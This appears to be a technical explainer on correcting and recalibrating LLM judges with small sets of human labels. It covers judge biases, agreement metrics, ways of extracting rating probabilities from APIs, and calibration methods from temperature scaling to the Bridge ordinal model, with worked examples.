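# Improving and recalibrating LLM judges with a small set of human labels

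## LLM judges, human labels and three measures of agreement

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate a text, or to choose between two, in place of a person. Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, grade essays, check translations and evaluate search engines, because human raters are slow and expensive. The judges' ratings differ systematically from people's, and some methods try to remove this difference with a small set of human labels. People rate tens or hundreds of items, and an analyst uses their ratings to fit a correction, which is a function that predicts the human rating from the judge's output. Fitting this correction is called recalibration. The analyst then applies it to the unrated items. How much a given number of labels can help depends partly on which of several measures of agreement between the judge and people the analyst uses.

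### Rating one response, choosing between two

In absolute rating, the judge receives a prompt and one response and returns a point on a scale. For example, BigGen Bench is a set of test tasks for language models, each with a detailed five-level rubric. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses to the same prompt and returns A, B or a tie. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena provide human labels of this type by putting a question to two anonymous models and voting on the answers. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both types as a choice among ordered levels (five for the rubric; A, tie and B for the comparison), so the same statistical tools work for both.

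LLM judges handle ties poorly in pairwise comparisons. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports human choices on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Annotators called a tie in 13.8% of cases when asked which response was better overall, and in 72.4% when asked which was more truthful. The twelve LLM judges chose a tie far less often.

### How judges depart from people

Whether an LLM judge is too lenient or too harsh, and by how much, depends on the judge and the task. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found the leniency that people often complain about. They had three models grade translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and the models mostly used the top of the scale, whereas human graders spread their marks across it. Two audits from 2026 point mostly the other way. In *LLM Judges as Raters*,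 Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1000. Eleven averaged below the human reference, the harshest by 189 points, and the other averaged 30 points above it. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Deducting a standard allowance for generosity will therefore often make a judge's scores less accurate.

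It is also not always a constant offset, because some judges leave parts of the scale unused. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes compressed scales in the grading of student essays, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which scores bunched toward the centre. Some of this compression can be an artefact. If an analyst groups essays by a noisy human score, the top group will include essays scored too high by chance, and any second rater will seem harsh on them. Sunkavalli checked for this on four sets of English essays with two human raters each, using one rater's scores to form the groups and the other's as the reference. The compression remained in two sets, was absent in the third and was reversed in the fourth.

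Position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first (or second), has shrunk in the stronger models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the two answers to 439 questions and measured how many more verdicts changed than when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 per 100 for five LLM judges from 2026. Small models can still be heavily biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first response's share of wins was within 0.2 percentage points of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 19.2 points away from it for Qwen 3 8B. Some recent commercial models are also exceptions to the trend, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favored the second position when comparing summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026).

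The evidence conflicts on whether LLM judges favour longer or shorter responses than people do, so a user can't predict the direction of the difference on a new task. Ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested chose the longer response more often than people did on the same pairs (64.9% against 60.2% on average). Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six of their judges favoured shorter responses than people did, on both of their datasets. The first result is a count of choices, while the second is the effect of length in a statistical model that also includes other features of the text, such as formatting and creativity. Lukassen and colleagues report that judges from 2026 mark down padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it.

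### Why labels are few

Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour on average, and each comparison took about 12 minutes because it included five separate choices with written reasons. That comes to $5 a comparison, or $500 for a hundred, before any review. Quality control adds to the cost. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) used three expert annotators for each of 1,994 answers, after a 350-task pilot in which annotators had to reach 80% accuracy to continue.

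With many thousands of human labels, one might fine-tune the judge, which means training its weights further on those labels. A few dozen labels provide little to train on. Users also often can't access the weights, because they reach the model through an inference API, a paid service that returns only the model's outputs and not its weights or internal activations. Correcting the judge's results requires access only to its outputs. The method of van den Burg and colleagues uses just the label the judge chose and doesn't need its probabilities.

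### Accuracy, cross-entropy and calibration error

Suppose a judge, raw or corrected, assigns a probability to each possible rating of an item, and each item has a human label.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the most probable rating equals the human label. It doesn't depend on how probable that rating was, so on a yes-or-no question, a probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99.

Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the human label. For n items with labels yᵢ, it is −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ). It is also called log loss or negative log-likelihood, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A judge that gives probability 1 to every human label scores 0, and one that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question scores 0.69 nats. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of the human label approaches zero, so a few confident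 mistakes can dominate the average.

Calibration error is the distance between predicted probabilities and the frequencies with which the ratings occur. If a judge gives "approve" a probability of 0.8 on each of a hundred items, about eighty should be approved. Exact probabilities rarely repeat, so items have to be grouped to measure this. For each rating level, Maia Polo and colleagues sort the test items by predicted probability into ten bins with equal numbers of items, compare the mean prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the gaps. Lukassen and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and weight each by the number of items in it, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. They also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the 0 or 1 outcome.

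Cross-entropy and calibration error can improve while accuracy stays the same. For example, a judge might give probability 0.95 to "people will approve" on a large group of items, of which people approve 70%. Its expected cross-entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.95 + 0.3 ln 0.05), or about 0.93 nats. Nearly all of that comes from the 30% of items where the judge gave the actual label a probability of only 0.05. Replacing 0.95 with 0.70 throughout lowers the cross-entropy to 0.61 nats and the calibration error from 0.25 to zero. Accuracy stays at 70%, since "approve" is still the more probable rating for every item. The last row of the table is for a variation discussed below.

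| Prediction | Cross-entropy (nats) | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every item (raw judge) | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 70% |
| 0.70 for every item (corrected) | 0.61 | 0 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 0.95 for one half, 0.45 for the other (new input) | 0.44 | 0 | 0.15 | 75% |

Real judges show similar gaps. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 490 response pairs in which the judge stated the probability that response A was better. A won 76% of the time in the bin where the stated probability averaged 0.88, and 46% of the time in the bin where it averaged 0.69. Correcting the first bin would not change the predicted winner, as in the worked example. Correcting the second would lower the probability below one half, which would change the predicted winner and improve accuracy as well as calibration.

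### Wrong probabilities and missing information

A judge may rank items sensibly and still give them the wrong scores. Lyu and Thompson illustrate this with a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits, and a judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but three are usable by the worker's ratings and none by the judge's. Adding four points to each of the judge's scores makes them match the worker's, and a handful of labels would be enough to find that offset.

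Other faults cannot be fixed this way. A correction that uses only the judge's output gives the same result for any two items with the same output, so it cannot distinguish them even if people like one and dislike the other. An increasing correction also never changes the judge's ordering of the items.

Suppose the group in the worked example consists of two equally common kinds of response: those that cite a source, which people approve 95% of the time, and those that don't, which people approve 45% of the time. The raw judge gives both kinds 0.95. A correction that uses only this score can do no better than predict 0.70 for every response, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the two kinds apart. If the correction also uses whether the response cites a source, it can predict 0.95 and 0.45. Cross-entropy then falls to 0.44 nats and accuracy rises to 75%. Of the raw judge's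 cross-entropy of 0.93 nats, 0.32 came from wrong probabilities and 0.17 from missing information. The remaining 0.44 comes from variation that neither the score nor the citation explains.

In practice, the share of error that correction can remove can be much smaller. Lyu and Thompson fitted an increasing function from judge scores to worker ratings and tested it on held-out tasks. It reduced the average gap between judge and workers to 0.003 points or less on the nine-point scale. But the best judge's corrected scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, and their typical error was 1.85 points, compared with a spread of 1.94 in the ratings themselves. It is impossible to tell from these data how much of the unexplained variance was due to missing information, because only one worker rated each response and another might have rated it differently.

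### What counts as correct

Human labels are noisy, and how noisy depends on the task. When Han and colleagues asked annotators to check answers against a reference answer, agreement between annotators averaged 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for news summaries, where ratings are a matter of taste. In the data that van den Burg and colleagues used, human raters gave the same mark between 21% and 32% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating.

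In this field, "correct" therefore means only that a judgment matches the chosen human reference. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an error rate computed against fallible labels measures agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. Maia Polo and colleagues allow the reference to be one person's rating, a consensus of several people, or some other proxy.

The choice of reference can change whether the raw or the corrected judge looks better. Suppose that in the first version of the example the 70% reflects differences between people, so that 70% of raters would approve any given item. The right probability is then 0.70 if the reference is a single rater, 0.78 if it is the majority of three independent raters, and close to 1 if it is the majority of a very large panel. With the very large panel, the raw judge's 0.95 would be a better prediction than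 the "corrected" 0.70. Labels for fitting a correction and labels for testing it should therefore come from the same kind of reference.

### Single items and averages

The same labels can be used to improve the prediction for each item, for instance to decide which responses a person should look at. They can also be used to improve the estimate of an average, such as the share of acceptable responses or the rate at which one system beats another.

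An uncorrected judge's approval rate is a poor estimate of the share of responses that are good. If 70% of a system's responses are good by the human reference, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 40% of the rest, it will approve 75% overall. Judging more responses reduces the random error but does not remove the five-point bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers the general case of this bias. Estimators that remove it do not necessarily improve the prediction for any single response.

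An accurate estimate of the average is equally weak evidence that a judge is accurate on single items. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the judges' scores directly to the workers' acceptance decisions, the estimated overall acceptance rate came within 0.1 percentage points of the true one. But a constant fitted to the same labels, without the judges' scores, did about as well.

The two aims can call for different judges. Lyu and Thompson randomly split their test tasks in half 1,000 times, each time choosing a judge on one half and testing it on the other. When they chose the judge that ordered responses best, the average error in the share of acceptable responses was 10.5 percentage points. When they instead chose a judge for its low error in that share, the average error fell to 5.8 points, while accuracy in ordering pairs fell by less than two percentage points.

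## Getting probabilities from a judge reached only through an API

A correction needs a score from the judge for every item, and a probability for each possible rating gives it more information than the rating alone. A judge might put nearly all its probability on 4 for one response and split it almost evenly between 4 and 5 for another, yet output "4" both times.

An analyst who reaches the judge through an API can read the log probabilities of the rating tokens, sample many ratings, ask the judge to state its confidence, or settle for the rating alone. The analyst has to use the same method on labelled and unlabelled items, because a correction fitted to one kind of score doesn't carry over to another. The API cost therefore grows with the size of the whole collection, not just with the few items that people rated.

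### Log probabilities of the rating tokens

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the largest probabilities. The analyst tells the judge to answer with only the rating, then reads the log probabilities at the rating's position. Maia Polo and colleagues asked for a single integer from 1 to 5, with no spaces or line breaks before it. For pairwise comparisons, they asked for A, B or C, where C meant a tie. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the same rating.

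Suppose the API returns log probabilities that exponentiate to 0.60 for "4", 0.10 for "4" with a space in front, 0.20 for "5" and 0.06 for "3". The two forms of 4 add up to 0.70, and all the ratings add up to 0.96. Dividing by 0.96 gives probabilities of 0.06, 0.73 and 0.21 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Their weighted average is 4.15, a finer score than the "4" the judge would most likely print.

Reading the ratings' probabilities directly from the API takes one call and about one output token per item, with no sampling error. It works badly if the judge tends to begin with something other than a rating, such as "The" or "Score", because the ratings then share only a small part of the probability. Checking that their total is close to 1 will catch this. The list that the API returns may also omit an unlikely rating, whose probability is then small but not necessarily zero.

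A more basic drawback is that the judge has to rate the response without first reasoning about it in writing. Maia Polo and colleagues say such reasoning typically improves judgments.

### Why one chain of reasoning is not enough

Reading the log probabilities of the rating after the judge has reasoned doesn't solve the problem, because the rating then depends on the reasoning the judge happened to write.

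A judge might check a response for errors and, in one run out of four, decide that it has found one. In those runs it approves the response with probability 0.02, and in the others with probability 0.98, so over many runs it approves 74% of the time. An analyst who reads the log probabilities from a single run will see 0.98 or 0.02, not 0.74. Maia Polo and colleagues call this a bias toward the ratings that fit the reasoning in that run.

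The probability that the analyst wants is an average over all the chains of reasoning r that the judge might write:

P(rating = k) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(rating = k | r)

There are too many chains to list, so Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the sum from a sample of them. The estimate has to average the probabilities, rather than their logits. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which many corrections work. In the example, averaging the logits and converting back would give 0.875 instead of 0.74.

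If a model returns log probabilities after visible reasoning, the analyst can convert them to probabilities and average these over the runs instead of counting the final ratings. Both estimates are right on average, and averaging the probabilities never gives a higher variance. The reduction in variance is small when the reasoning nearly determines the rating. Here it would be about 10%.

### Repeated sampling

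To sample, the analyst asks the judge to reason and then give its rating in a fixed format, sends the same prompt many times, and counts how often each rating comes back. Maia Polo and colleagues did this for the three open-weight judges (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Selene 1 Mini and Prometheus v2) in their tests of Bridge, their correction method. They drew 50 samples per item and kept an item only if every judge produced at least 25 valid ratings for it within 1,000 output tokens, which removed at most 10% of the items in each dataset. The removed items may be atypical, since a judge is more likely to reach the token limit on long or difficult ones.

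Log probabilities were used for the three GPT judges (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) because sampling would have cost too much. The GPT judges therefore rated without reasoning, while the open judges rated with reasoning, so any difference between the two groups could come from the method as well as the models.

With m samples, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/m). For a probability of 0.5 and 50 samples, it is about 0.07, so an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.36 to 0.64. With 25 valid samples, the error rises to 0.10, and halving it takes four times as many samples. Probabilities close to 1 are also hard to tell apart. A judge that gives the top rating 99% of the time will give it in all 50 samples about 60% of the time, and will then look the same as one that always gives it.

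This noise also weakens the apparent relation between the judge's score and the human ratings, so the fitted correction relies on the judge less than it would if the score were exact. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid for sampled scores if the number of samples per item grows faster than the number of labels. They drew 50 samples per item but fitted corrections on as many as 320 labels, and their two datasets hold thousands of labelled items. These numbers are far from meeting the condition, so the proof gives little assurance about intervals computed from data of this size, although the corrected predictions may still be good.

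Fifty chains of up to 1,000 tokens each can use up to 50,000 output tokens per item. At the standard prices in OpenAI's *Changelog*, that costs up to 50 cents an item for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.5 cents for the small GPT-6 Luna, excluding input. A thousand items could cost $500 with GPT-6.1 Sol, the same as the hundred human comparisons priced in the previous section. Some projects would do better to spend that money on more human labels.

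### Smoothing the probabilities

If all 50 samples give the top rating, the estimated probabilities are 1 for that rating and 0 for the other four. The logit of 1 is infinite, so a correction that works with logits can't use it. The zeros also make the raw judge's cross-entropy infinite if even one human label falls on a rating that the judge never gave.

Maia Polo and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant, such as 0.01, to each probability and dividing by the new total. On a five-point scale, the top rating's probability goes from 1 to 1.01/1.05, or about 0.96, and each of the others goes from 0 to just under 0.01. The logit of the top rating is then 3.2. With 50 samples, adding 0.01 to each frequency is the same as adding half an imaginary sample to each rating.

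They apply the same constant to log probabilities, where it removes real information. The table shows its effect on the probability of one of the five ratings.

| Original probability | After smoothing | Original logit | Logit after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.961 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.962 | infinite | 3.2 |

Smoothing makes probabilities of 0.999 and 1 almost the same. This loses nothing when the probabilities are estimated from 50 samples, which are too few to distinguish the two values. Log probabilities are precise enough to distinguish them, and if the difference predicts human ratings, a smaller smoothing constant would preserve it. The analyst can compare a few constants on the validation set, but shouldn't choose one by its results on the test set.

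### Confidence stated in words or digits

Another option is to ask the judge for its confidence, which takes one call and works with any model that returns text. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges to rate whether an answer was correct with a single number from 0 to 1. They allowed at most eight output tokens, took the first number they found, and moved any value outside the range to the nearest end. If there was no readable number, they recorded 0.5 and kept the item. Unreadable output need not be a problem with a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they reached through an API, gave a usable number for all 320 items.

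The judge writes its probability as ordinary generated text, and nothing in the procedure makes that number match how often the judge is right. For the eight small open judges in their main experiment, the raw numbers had an average Brier score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering 0.5 every time would have scored. The correct answers in that experiment came from automatic checks rather than human raters. The stated probabilities in the previous section's test on 490 response pairs were also unreliable. A correction can still make such numbers usable as long as higher numbers tend to go with better responses.

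Stated values of exactly 0 and 1 need care because their logits are infinite. Afrin and Shihab replaced them with 0.000001 and 0.999999, which have logits of about −13.8 and 13.8. The logit of 0.95 is only 2.9, so in a correction that is linear in the logit, the step from 0.95 to 1 counts almost four times as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.95. If a judge routinely outputs "1.0", its mistakes on those items can dominate the fit. Clipping to between 0.01 and 0.99 would keep the logits between −4.6 and 4.6.

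The judge can instead express its confidence by choosing from phrases such as "fairly sure" and "certain". An analyst can treat each phrase as a category and estimate how often people agree with the judge when it uses that phrase. This avoids guessing what number "fairly sure" stands for, but each phrase needs enough human labels of its own. If the judge reasons before stating its confidence, in digits or in words, the stated confidence depends on that one chain of reasoning, just as the log probabilities do.

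### The bare rating

The simplest score is the rating itself. It takes one call, and every API can provide it.

Its weakness is that the correction has very few distinct scores to work with. With a yes-or-no judge, it can only use estimates of how often people approve when the judge says yes and how often they approve when it says no. If the judge rejects 20 of 100 labelled items, the second rate is estimated from 20 labels and has a standard error of up to 0.11. A more detailed scale helps if the judge uses all of it. Asking the judge for its second choice may also help. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.28 from bare ratings, 0.36 when the judge's runner-up rating was added, and 0.37 from full probability distributions.

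A bare rating is also a single sample, so a model that would give a 4 in 60% of runs and a 5 in the rest may return either. The analyst can reduce this variation in some models by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, but several of the newest models don't allow this.

### What current APIs return

Many of OpenAI's newer models do not return log probabilities while they are reasoning. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide as of late November 2026, instructs developers to remove the settings for log probabilities and temperature from any request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that value, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models OpenAI ranks highest for complex work, do not. An analyst can still sample ratings from those two, but can't get log probabilities or adjust how much the samples vary.

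This means choosing between a stronger judge that reasons and a weaker or non-reasoning judge whose probabilities are available. Neither is always better. An analyst with a validation set can fit a correction to each and compare the results, taking the cost of sampling into account.

Other settings and the choice of endpoint can also make log probabilities unavailable. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that log probabilities came back empty whenever the request also forced the answer into a fixed JSON format, even with reasoning turned off. According to an undated reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Gemini did not yet support log probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible endpoint, which is separate from its native API. Because support varies by model, endpoint and setting, an analyst should test the exact combination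 before designing a correction around it.

Older models may allow more, but they don't stay available. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, as of autumn 2026, listed a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for GPT-4.1-nano, one of the three judges from which Maia Polo and colleagues took log probabilities. The page listed no shutdown date for the other two, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini.

OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, returns probabilities directly. It left beta on October 22, 2026. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a developer can ask it to estimate the probability that a condition is true, choose among fixed options, or rate an input against the ordered levels of a rubric. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output, so a thousand items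 of 2,000 tokens each would cost about 20 cents.

For a pairwise comparison, the analyst could ask whether response A is better than response B. For a five-point scale, the analyst could ask four yes-or-no questions: whether the response deserves at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on. The differences between successive probabilities give the probability of each rating, although probabilities from separate questions may not always decrease as they should. One request can contain up to 400 questions. The results still need smoothing, since Willison's example returned a probability of exactly 0.0 when asked whether a photograph of pelicans contained any mammals. Like any other raw score, they also need testing against human labels.

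### Scores from inside the model

An analyst with access to a model's weights can use information that log probabilities don't contain. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its token probabilities come from the last one. *Beyond the Surface* introduces LAGER, which also uses earlier layers, based on the finding that the middle and upper layers often agree with human judgments better than the last layer does. LAGER computes a value for each rating token at several layers, combines these values across the layers, converts the results into probabilities, and takes the average rating weighted by those probabilities. It does not change the model's weights.

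On three sets of human ratings, LAGER improved the rank correlation with those ratings by up to 7.5% over the best competing method. It also matched or beat methods that have the judge generate reasoning, without generating any itself.

An analyst who gets log probabilities from an API can copy LAGER's last step, as in the average of 4.15 above, but can't combine the layers. The 7.5% is only LAGER's largest gain, and it comes from comparing methods that use the same model. A stronger judge behind an API might still agree with people better than LAGER on a weaker open model. Rank correlation measures only whether the scores put responses in the right order, so LAGER's scores would still need a correction before an analyst could read them as predictions of what people will say.

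## Fitting a correction from judge scores to human ratings

Corrections differ mainly in how many parameters the analyst must estimate from the labelled items. A formula with one or two parameters can correct only a few kinds of error. Adding parameters lets it correct many more, but twenty labels aren't enough to estimate twenty parameters.

Most of these formulas work on the logit scale. This scale is unbounded, so after multiplying a logit or adding to it, the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) still converts the result into a valid probability. The usual way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that minimise cross-entropy on the fitting set.

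### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling has one parameter, β. It raises each of the judge's probabilities to the power β and divides by the new total:

qₖ = pₖ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

The temperature is 1/β. The same formula controls randomness when a language model generates text, but here the analyst applies it afterwards, to the rating probabilities. Values of β below 1 make the judge less confident. For example, β = 0.5 turns probabilities of (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) for three ratings into (0.20, 0.28, 0.52).

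Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their image and document datasets. They applied it to the network's internal scores, which an inference API may not return. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the probabilities alone give exactly the same result. They trace the idea to a test the statistician Cox published in 1958. Cox read an estimated β above 1 as a sign that the probabilities vary too little, and one between 0 and 1 as a sign that they vary too much.

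On a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling multiplies the logit by a positive number β, which leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged and keeps every other probability on the same side of 0.5. It therefore can't correct a judge that leans toward one answer. In the earlier test on 490 response pairs, response A won 76% of the pairs with an average stated probability of 0.88, but only 46% of those with an average of 0.69, and temperature scaling can't turn 0.69 into 0.46.

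Platt scaling adds a second parameter. For a judge's probability s, the corrected probability is

q = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

The curve with a = 1.10 and b = −1.04 passes through both of those points. Its slope, a, is close to 1, so the judge's probabilities were spread out about as much as they should have been, and nearly all of the error was a constant bias toward A. An analyst who shows the judge every pair in both orders and averages the logits can often omit b. If people also saw the pairs in random order, the choice of which response to call A is arbitrary, and neither the judge nor the people can be biased toward it.

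Platt scaling should take the logit as its input, not the probability. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (*Beyond sigmoids*, 2017) point out that no S-shaped curve fitted to raw probabilities can leave them unchanged, so fitting one to a classifier that is already well calibrated will make its calibration worse. With the logit as input, a slope of a = 1 and an intercept of b = 0 leave every probability unchanged.

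### Beta calibration and isotonic regression

A judge might be overconfident when it approves a response but not when it rejects one. Platt scaling can't treat the two ends of the scale differently. Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, can do so with three parameters:

logit(q) = a ln(s) − b ln(1 − s) + c

The parameter b controls the result when s is close to 1, because ln(s) is then almost zero, and a controls it when s is close to 0. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.91 while 0.01 stays at 0.01. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on the logit.

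Any logistic regression program can fit this curve if the analyst supplies ln(s) and −ln(1 − s) as two inputs. If either coefficient is negative, the corrected probability falls over part of the range as the judge's score rises. Kull and colleagues suggest dropping the input with the negative coefficient and fitting again.

Beta calibration has been tested on 41 datasets and seven types of classifier, none of them an LLM judge, and no other method did significantly better. But the Platt scaling in that comparison took raw probabilities as input, which may explain part of beta calibration's advantage.

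Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing function f that minimises Σ(f(sᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 if people approved item i and 0 if they didn't. It assumes nothing else about the shape of f. The solution is a step function, which a program finds by sorting the items by score and merging neighbouring groups whenever the group with higher scores has a lower approval rate. Six items with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, in order of score, get corrected probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.

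Three of these six items now have a predicted probability of exactly 1, based on only three labels. If new data included a single rejected item with a score in that range, the cross-entropy would be infinite. Isotonic regression needs more labels than the other methods because the data determine both the number of steps and their heights. In the smallest of the 41 datasets, with 96 items, Kull and colleagues fitted each correction on only about 26 labels. For one classifier, isotonic regression reduced cross-entropy from 0.193 to 0.189, while beta calibration and Platt scaling both reduced it to 0.139.

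### Ordinal regression and the Bridge model

These curves handle yes-or-no labels. For ratings from 1 to 5, or for A, tie and B, the natural extension is ordinal logistic regression. It places each item at a point Z on a line, called its latent score, and divides the line into ratings with a series of cutoffs. With ratings numbered from 0 to K and cutoffs α₁ < α₂ < … < α_K, the model is

P(rating < k) = σ(αₖ − Z), for k = 1, …, K

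The probability of a single rating is the difference between two neighbouring values of this function. Raising Z shifts probability toward the higher ratings, and moving a cutoff makes the rating on one side of it more likely and the rating on the other side less likely.

Bridge, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, applies this model twice. People's ratings of an item depend on a latent score Zʰ and cutoffs α. The judge's ratings depend on its own latent score Zˡ and its own cutoffs η. The full model has a term for covariates such as response length. Without it, Bridge assumes that the two latent scores are proportional:

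Zˡ = βZʰ, and therefore Zʰ = Zˡ/β

(This β is not the one in temperature scaling.) Nobody can observe Zʰ, but the judge's probabilities are available, and Zˡ can be worked out from them. Maia Polo and colleagues call their procedure the "logit trick":

1. Obtain the judge's probability for every rating of every item, from log probabilities or repeated samples, and smooth it.
2. Find the latent scores Zˡ (one for each item) and the judge's cutoffs η (shared by all items) that best reproduce these probabilities. The criterion is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the judge's. The first cutoff is fixed at 0, because adding the same number to every score and every cutoff would change nothing.
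3. Fit an ordinal logistic regression to the human labels with Zˡ as the only input. This gives the human cutoffs α and the slope parameter β.

Suppose the judge gives three ratings, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. If the first cutoff is 0, the lowest rating has probability σ(−Zˡ) = 0.10, so Zˡ = ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. The two lowest ratings have a combined probability of σ(η₂ − Zˡ) = 0.30, so the second cutoff is η₂ = 2.20 + ln(0.30/0.70) = 1.35.

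Suppose step 3 gives β = 2 and human cutoffs of 0.2 and 1.4. The human latent score is 2.20/2 = 1.10. The lowest rating has probability σ(0.2 − 1.10) = 0.29, and the lowest two together have probability σ(1.4 − 1.10) = 0.57. The table shows the results for this response and for another on which the judge is less sure. Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| | Latent score of judge | Judge's probabilities | Corrected probabilities |
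|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 2.20 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| Second response | 1.00 | 0.27, 0.32, 0.41 | 0.43, 0.29, 0.29 |

A β of 2 means the judge's latent scores are spread twice as widely as people's, so the correction halves them and the predictions become less confident. The human cutoffs then adjust how often each rating occurs.

Step 2 reproduces the judge's probabilities exactly when there is only one item, but usually can't when there are many, because all the items share cutoffs. For example, a third response with probabilities of (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) would need a second cutoff of 0.81 instead of 1.35, so the program can only fit the probabilities approximately.

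Maia Polo and colleagues mention a shortcut that avoids this optimisation by setting Zˡ to minus the logit of the lowest rating's probability. With yes-or-no ratings, it gives the same answer as step 2. On a longer scale, it ignores most of the judge's output and fails badly if the judge rarely uses the lowest rating. After smoothing with the constant 0.01 on a five-point scale, every response that never received a 1 would get the same latent score of 4.64, whether the judge rated it 2 or 5.

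Step 2 doesn't use human labels, so it can also include all the unrated items. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend estimating the latent scores of new and labelled items together where possible. The analyst then has to repeat step 3, because the judge's cutoffs may have changed.

For yes-or-no ratings, Bridge reduces to Platt scaling with a = 1/β and b = −α₁. This suggests estimating the slope 1/β instead of β. If the judge's scores are unrelated to people's ratings, the slope is close to zero and easy to estimate, while β is very large in magnitude and can switch sign from one sample of labels to the next.

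The main drawback of the ordinal model is that it reduces the judge's whole distribution to one number. A response for which the judge splits its probability between 1 and 5 may get about the same latent score as one for which it puts most of its probability on 3. The correction then predicts about the same human ratings for both responses, although people may disagree much more about the first.

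Estimating every cutoff is infeasible on a scale with many points, such as essay marks from 0 to 1000, so for such scales Maia Polo and colleagues model only the average rating. They divide the judge's expected rating by the maximum, take the logit, and fit a slope and an intercept, much as in Platt scaling. This model needs only two parameters, but it doesn't predict the probability of each rating.

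### Multinomial regression and the cost of parameters

Multinomial logistic regression ignores the order of the ratings. It gives each rating its own score, with one rating as the reference, and converts the scores into probabilities. Maia Polo and colleagues' "LogReg" baseline uses the judge's raw probabilities as inputs. On a five-level scale, each of the four non-reference ratings needs an intercept and a weight for each of the five probabilities. One of those weights is redundant because the probabilities add up to 1, which leaves five parameters per rating, or 20 in total.

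Their own multinomial version of Bridge uses fewer parameters, eight in total. It takes the log ratio of each rating's probability to the baseline rating's, and adjusts each ratio with a separate slope and intercept.

Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration are more flexible than temperature scaling. Both compute q = softmax(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of intercepts, and softmax exponentiates each score and divides the results by their sum. The input x is the network's internal scores in matrix scaling and the log probabilities in Dirichlet calibration. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Perello Nieto and colleagues, 2019) proposed Dirichlet calibration for classifiers of any type. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W is β times the identity matrix and b is zero. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction of this form that never changes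 the most probable rating.

| Correction for a five-level scale | Free parameters estimated from human labels |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 |
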